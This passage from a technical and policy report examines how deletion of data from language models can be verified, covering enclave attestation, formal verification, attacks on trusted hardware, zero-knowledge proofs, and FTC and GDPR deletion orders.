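| One question to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 198% |
| Dataset statistics, data on disk | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 73.9% |

The signatures take about a second. Most of the extra time goes into hashing, which takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record on disk and about 27 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model. This adds little to the time a long training run takes, but a lot to the time needed to produce a single answer.

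The comparison runs already used TDX, so the table excludes the overhead of the protected mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which moving data between the processor and the GPU was an important part of that overhead.

### What the formal verification covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches all possible exchanges of messages for an attack. They assumed an attacker who controls the network, the disk and the server's ordinary software, but cannot break hashes or signatures. Tamarin proved that the signing keys stay secret, that a verifier accepts a report only if the quoting enclave signed it, and that the reported output came from the reported operation and inputs.

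The proof represents training as an abstract function, so it does not cover the Python code that trains the model and computes the hashes. It also assumes that TDX works and treats the processor and GPU as a single protected unit. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, such as timing leaks.

### A deletion inside an enclave

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 patient notes and published a hash of the notes at the time. Forty patients then withdraw one note each. An attested deletion could go as follows:

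1. The hospital publishes the deletion program. The verifier reads it, calculates its measurement and sends a challenge.
2. The enclave loads the base model and the notes, and stops if their hashes differ from the published ones.
3. It takes out the 40 notes and trains a new adapter on the other 49,960. If the hospital only wants to drop the adapter, the enclave instead loads the base model alone.
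4. It runs a membership inference test on the 40 notes, with settings the verifier chose in advance.
5. It computes a digest of the challenge, the test settings, the score and the hashes of the base model, the notes, the forget set and the new adapter. The chip signs a report that contains this digest.

In *Proof of Unlearning*, Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022) deleted a record from a dataset of purchases and retrained a small network in an SGX enclave. The enclave signs the updated list of records, the retrained model and later predictions. It also signs a proof that the original model had trained on the record, so a provider cannot delete the record from another model and leave the real one unchanged. The list is a compact filter that wrongly reports about 0.3% of absent records as present, so a few people would see their record listed after a correct deletion. Eisenhofer and colleagues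 note that their framework, built for cryptographic proofs, can also describe this protocol.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to attest a model's test score. The auditor and the model provider send encrypted files to the same enclave, so the provider does not see the test questions and the auditor does not see the weights. The enclave signs the score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The prototype ran a compressed Llama-3.1-8B without a GPU for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

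| Part of the example | Who has shown it |
|---|---|
| Retraining without a deleted record | Weng and colleagues, on a two-layer network |
| Fine-tuning a large model on measured data | Chantasantitam and colleagues, with up to 8 billion parameters |
| Loading an approved base model and adapter | Li and colleagues, with up to 8 billion parameters |
| Signing a test score | Chantasantitam and colleagues and Schnabl and colleagues, on ordinary benchmarks |
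| Removing a forget set from a large model's measured data | None of them |
| Signing a membership test on deleted records | None of them |

So no work in the table has tested the designs in the last two rows, or the combination of all the parts in one report. The order-independent hash would make the first of these two rows fairly easy to implement. In the small example, deleting the record with the value 7 leaves 12 · 30 = 360, which has a remainder of 57 when divided by 101. Multiplying 57 by 7 gives 399, which has a remainder of 96, the original value. A patient who knows their own note and its position could use this to check that the hospital retrained on the original notes minus theirs, provided the remaining notes keep their old position numbers.

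The membership test matters much less here than after an approximate deletion, because the new adapter is itself a retrained reference. The test mainly catches mistakes, such as a copy of a deleted note under another patient's name. After an approximate deletion, the same enclave could train a reference to compare the test score with. Checks on a model's internal states need a faithful runtime, which an enclave could also provide.

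If the hospital drops the adapter, the hash of the base model doesn't prove that the adapter is gone, because a server can load the right base model and attach an adapter in memory. The attestation report also has to cover any adapter and the scale at which the server applies it. Li and colleagues check both before their service starts. In a local test with two prompts, disabling the adapter gave exactly the same output as setting its scale to zero.

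### Which claims the report supports

The attestation report directly supports the claim about weights, one of the four claims behind "it was removed". It links a particular adapter to training that left out the 40 notes. It does not show that the base model never learned from those notes, because the base model's hash only identifies the model.

Verifying the claim about the service requires more attestation reports. In the design of Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave that answers users loads a model only if its hash matches that of the audited model, and it signs each answer together with that hash. This protects users who check the signature, but the hospital could still run the old adapter on another server for everyone else.

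Like a cryptographic proof, hardware attestation does not support the claims about storage and copies, because the hospital can keep the notes and the old adapter on its own disk.

### Certificates for a model the verifier cannot see

A verifier can use a hash of secret weights to confirm only that the server has loaded a particular file. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes linking the hash to a property of the weights. An auditing program with public code runs a public list of tests on the secret file inside an enclave, then produces a certificate containing the file's hash, the tests and their verdict. When a server later loads the file, it reports the file's hash, and the verifier looks for a certificate with the same hash. The server and the auditing enclave can use different kinds of hardware.

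Imamura built a small version that runs inside SGX and scans Python code for security problems. Imamura only sketches how to apply it to model weights, where the verdict would be the model's scores on a security benchmark. A membership inference score could replace those scores.

A provider can run many audits and show only the best one. In the hospital's case, it could retrain with different random seeds until one adapter gets a good score by luck. Imamura recommends that verifiers prescribe the tests they require. Verifiers would also need to fix the seed or ask for the results of every attempt.

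### When a certificate stops being valid

The certificate has no expiry date because it describes a finished computation, but it depends on the trusted parts of the platform, such as the processor's firmware. If somebody finds a serious flaw in them, the manufacturer can release a fixed version and revoke the old one. Certificates issued under the old version then fail the check, even if they are accurate, and the provider has to repeat the computation on the repaired platform. Such flaws are not rare. Intel released firmware updates for high-severity flaws in some TDX modules in February (Intel, 2026) and again in August (Intel, 2026).

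Repeating a deletion can be much harder than repeating a software audit. Retraining usually gives slightly different weights, so unless its training is exactly repeatable, the hospital would have to deploy a new adapter as well as issue a new certificate. The membership test also requires the deleted notes, which the hospital should no longer have. Patients could resubmit their notes, but that would defeat much of the purpose of the deletion.

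A verifier might instead accept the old certificate if a public log shows that it existed before anyone announced the flaw. This would rule out forgery by people who learned of the flaw from the announcement, but not by someone who found it earlier.

### Who controls the building

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack that compromised attestation on current Intel and AMD servers. Imamura reports that it can extract the keys that sign attestation reports, with equipment that costs less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for a computation that never took place. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on the same protected virtual machines.

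*TEE.fail* (2025) reports Intel's reply that its products are not meant to withstand such physical attacks. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD took the same position and planned no fix. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. Some designers had counted on that protection. A few months before the attack, Schnabl and colleagues listed physical attackers among those their system would keep out.

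*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists. It demonstrates an attack that uses brief physical access to make a TDX machine with altered software pass as a trusted one. The paper lists data-centre staff, suppliers and authorities with legal powers among those who could get such access.

The provider is the most obvious suspect for faking a deletion report, because it has a reason to do so and, if it owns the server, the access as well. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral third party host the enclave, such as a cloud company with well-guarded data centres. Attestation then depends on who controls the building as well as on the chip. Intel notes that a server's owner can show during attestation which machines it controls, and therefore how well it protects them.

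An ordinary attested connection may not show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research in which a user could check a genuine machine but then be connected to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The finding matters most for the claim about the service, where each user connects to the enclave and sends it questions. Physical security is not always enough either, since XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a way to forge reports on AMD's SEV-SNP with software alone.

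### Cost and trust compared with zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof of one training step took about 15 minutes for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Using hardware attestation, PAL\*M added 24 minutes to the entire training of a language model with 124 million parameters. According to Imamura, the methods differ in speed because a zero-knowledge proof has to encode the computation as equations, while an enclave runs existing software with few changes and slows it by a roughly constant factor. Of the two, only attestation is clearly practical today for a deletion from a large language model.

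Attestation takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof but requires trusting more parties. It depends on the chip's design, the manufacturer's keys and certificates, the people with access to the server and all the software inside the enclave, while a zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematical assumptions, correct software and, in some systems, a setup whose secrets nobody kept. A newly discovered hardware flaw can invalidate old attestations but doesn't affect zero-knowledge proofs.

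Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each verifier can choose which report to trust. A cautious verifier could insist that all the reports agree, so a forger would have to break every platform. But the hospital would have to send its notes and weights to every platform, and a break in any one could expose both.

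## What regulators accept as proof of deletion

Regulators have ordered companies to delete algorithms since at least 2019, and they usually accept a signed statement from the company as proof. The most detailed examples come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but it does not define erasure for a trained model.

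### What Everalbum had to delete

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had improperly used customers' photos to train facial-recognition models. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the remedy, deleting the algorithms, to a 2019 order against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica, which also covered algorithms. But according to JOLT Digest, FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum requirement an "important course correction", because Google and Facebook had been able to keep their algorithms after earlier privacy cases. Weil (2021) quotes the FTC's acting chair, Rebecca Slaughter, who compared the remedy to making a company give up money it had earned through deceptive marketing.

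The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* sets these deadlines, counted from the day the FTC issued the order:

| What Everalbum had to delete | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| Face embeddings (numbers that describe a face) of users who had not expressly consented to them | 90 days |
| Any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users | 90 days |

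For each item, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted or destroyed the item. It could keep an item if a government agency asked for it or the law required it, for example as evidence in a lawsuit. The statement then had to describe what the company was keeping and why.

The clause on models is broader than the clauses on data. Everalbum could keep the photos of active users, but it had to destroy every model trained on any Ever user's biometric information. The words "in part" also seem to rule out unlearning as a way to comply, because a model that has unlearned some photos was still developed partly with them. Everalbum could train a new model on photos from users who had given express consent.

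The same wording would probably cover an adapter trained on the data and any model merged with that adapter, but not a base model trained without the data. It is less clear whether the wording would cover a distilled model, which may not have been trained directly on the photos.

### Deleting models that nobody had identified

The next important case concerned Kurbo, a children's weight-management app owned by WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that the companies had collected personal information from children under 13 without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. A court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022 (FTC, 2022), and the companies paid a $1.5 million penalty.

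Wiley Rein's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the main terms. The companies had 30 days to destroy personal information from accounts without parental notice and consent. They had 90 days to destroy any model or algorithm developed wholly or partly with the children's data and to confirm this in a sworn statement.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC had not accused the companies of training any model on this data and that nobody had identified such a model. The companies may therefore have had nothing to destroy. An outsider would find it as hard to verify that no model ever existed as to verify that the companies had destroyed one.

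Later orders used similar terms. According to Lathrop GPM, settlements required the education platform Edmodo to delete models and algorithms, and the camera company Ring to delete customers' videos, face data and any products derived from them.

### How a sworn statement works

A sworn statement relies on legal liability. The signatory declares under penalty of perjury that it is true, and gives their name, title and the date. The Everalbum order does not require the statement to include test results, digests of the deleted files or a description of how the company searched for copies. A signatory who knew the statement was false may have committed a crime, and the company may also have to pay civil penalties for each violation of the order.

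The threat of a perjury charge gives the signatory a strong reason not to lie, but it does less to prevent mistakes. An executive who believes the engineers found every copy has not committed perjury if a forgotten backup turns up later, although the company may still have violated the order.

The deterrent also depends on the chance of getting caught. If a company could earn $10 million by secretly keeping a model and had a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. This calculation leaves out the signatory's own risk of prosecution, which may matter more to them than the company's profit.

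To detect violations of the Everalbum order, the FTC can demand further sworn reports and records, due within ten days, interview employees who agree to talk, and pose as a customer. The company must also keep all records needed to show full compliance. The order doesn't mention training logs or membership inference tests, but these powers look broad enough for the FTC to ask for them.

A sworn statement can also cover claims that technical evidence, such as a membership test or hardware attestation, cannot prove. For example, an executive can swear that no copy remains on another disk and face the consequences if that is a lie.

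### Orders and settlements in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the FTC (2025) finalised an order against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which had sold data about people's visits to clinics and places of worship. Hunton reports that the FTC's final orders against location data brokers required them to delete their historic location data and any "data products" developed with it. The Gravy Analytics order defines these products as any model, algorithm or derived data in the companies' custody or control.

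The FTC has since moved away from this remedy. Its case against the dating site OkCupid concerned photos and other user data that OkCupid had given to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in 2014. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed in court on 30 March, prohibits OkCupid and Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. It does not require anyone to delete data or models.

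On the same day, FTC commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, add that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require data deletion either. According to Alston & Bird, the FTC was also told to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation.

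Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the OKCupid data, which included 3 million photos. On 16 April, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also destroyed any models built with this data and had never given the data to anyone else. It took these steps even though the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing and it was not a defendant in the case.

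Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company knows whether the models survive through licences or derived models. The public therefore has the company's word that it deleted the data and the models, but no technical evidence.

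### What Article 17 leaves undefined

Article 17 of the GDPR gives a person the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. The right applies, for example, if the organisation no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal obligations and some research. The organisation normally has one month to respond, and can extend this by two more.

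Staufer (2025) reports in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that Google receives an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its search results. The task is fairly clear for a search engine, because Google can remove an entry from its index. A language model has no such entry, because what it learned about a person is spread across its weights.

Article 17 does not say whether weights can count as personal data. Even if they can, it does not say whether the provider must match a retrained reference, come within some ε of it, or only stop the model from repeating the information. It also does not specify what evidence the provider must give the person, although the GDPR elsewhere requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with its principles.

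The right also concerns information about a person, while most unlearning methods remove training records. If a model learned someone's profession from hundreds of web pages, deleting one page may have almost no effect. Staufer therefore proposes testing whether a model has learned a particular fact about a person. The score is

score = [L(generic) − L(person)] − α · average[L(generic) − L(similar name)]

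L is the model's total loss on a sentence such as "Jane's profession is biologist". The generic version replaces "Jane" with a phrase such as "This person". Suppose the loss is 12 for the generic sentence and 9 for Jane's, a drop of 3. If names similar to Jane's lower the loss by 1 on average and α is 1, the score is 2. The test repeats this for other professions and counts the fact as learned if Jane's true profession scores highest. The adjustment for similar names helps separate knowledge about Jane from guesses based on her name.

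Staufer tested what 15 language models had memorised about 200 people and found that memorisation increased with a person's presence on the web and with the size of the model. This test could help someone decide what to ask a provider to erase. It could also show afterwards whether the model still favours the true answer, but not whether the provider has removed the underlying records.

### When a model counts as anonymous

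European regulators have disagreed about whether the GDPR applies to a model's weights. Staufer reports that the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark consider language models to contain statistical relationships between tokens, not personal data. On that view, a person could ask a provider to erase its training files, but Article 17 would not apply to the weights.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, concluding that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". Authorities must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely, for every person whose data the provider used, that someone could extract that person's data from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident.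 The assessment must cover all means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

In this assessment, the EDPB says authorities can consider how well the model resists membership inference, extraction of training data, reconstruction and similar attacks, as well as the provider's training methods, documentation and choice of data. The EDPB sets no maximum AUC or true positive rate in its opinion, and it cautions that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Because the standard applies to every person, a good average score would not be enough if the model still exposed a few people's records.

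Anonymity is also separate from deletion. A model can count as anonymous even if a person's record still has some influence on its weights. The GDPR then no longer applies to the model, so the provider does not have to remove that influence. Even after deleting one person's record perfectly, a provider could still have a model that reveals other people's data.

The opinion also covers models that a company trained unlawfully. An authority may order the company to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it may order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate.

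In July 2025, the French data protection authority, CNIL, issued recommendations to help developers assess whether the GDPR applies to their model. The recommendations also suggest adding robust filters to the surrounding system to avoid processing personal data. A filter does not change the model's weights, so it is not evidence of deletion.

### Whether to require technical evidence

As of 5 December 2026, no regulator is publicly known to have required or accepted a membership inference test, a cryptographic proof or a hardware attestation as evidence that a company deleted data from a model. Opinion 28/2024 comes closest, but it treats resistance to attacks as evidence of anonymity rather than of deletion. Regulators publish little of their correspondence with companies, so they may have seen such evidence in private.

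The main argument for requiring technical checks is that nobody outside the company can verify a bare statement of deletion. The company has a financial reason to keep a valuable model, and even an honest executive may not know about every copy or every duplicate record in the training data. Technical checks could catch some of these mistakes before anyone signs the statement.

The main argument against accepting membership inference tests as proof of deletion is that regulators could easily misread the results. Staufer warns that current privacy attacks on language models can give a false sense of privacy. A rule requiring an AUC near 0.5 would have rejected the correctly retrained models on BookMIA and accepted models so badly damaged that they could hardly predict text. Companies could also adjust a model until it passed the test without removing the data's influence.

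Testing can also conflict with deletion, because a before-and-after test requires the deleted records and the old model, which the company is supposed to destroy. The exception in the Everalbum order would have let the FTC ask the company to keep both for an audit, but the company would then have held people's photos for longer.

The value of technical evidence depends on what the regulator has ordered. If the company has to destroy the whole model, there is no unlearned model to test, but the regulator could ask for a digest of each affected model before its destruction. An investigator could then use the digest to recognise an identical copy found later, though further training would change the digest.

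The case for technical evidence is much stronger if the company is allowed to keep a model after removing some data from it, because even its own engineers may not know enough to swear to how much the data still influences the model. The company could swear to the procedure it followed and support this with a replayable log or a hardware attestation of which code ran on which data. Membership tests would be more useful for starting an investigation than for ending one. For example, if a model still ranked a random canary near the top after a claimed deletion, the regulator would have good reason to demand the company's training records.
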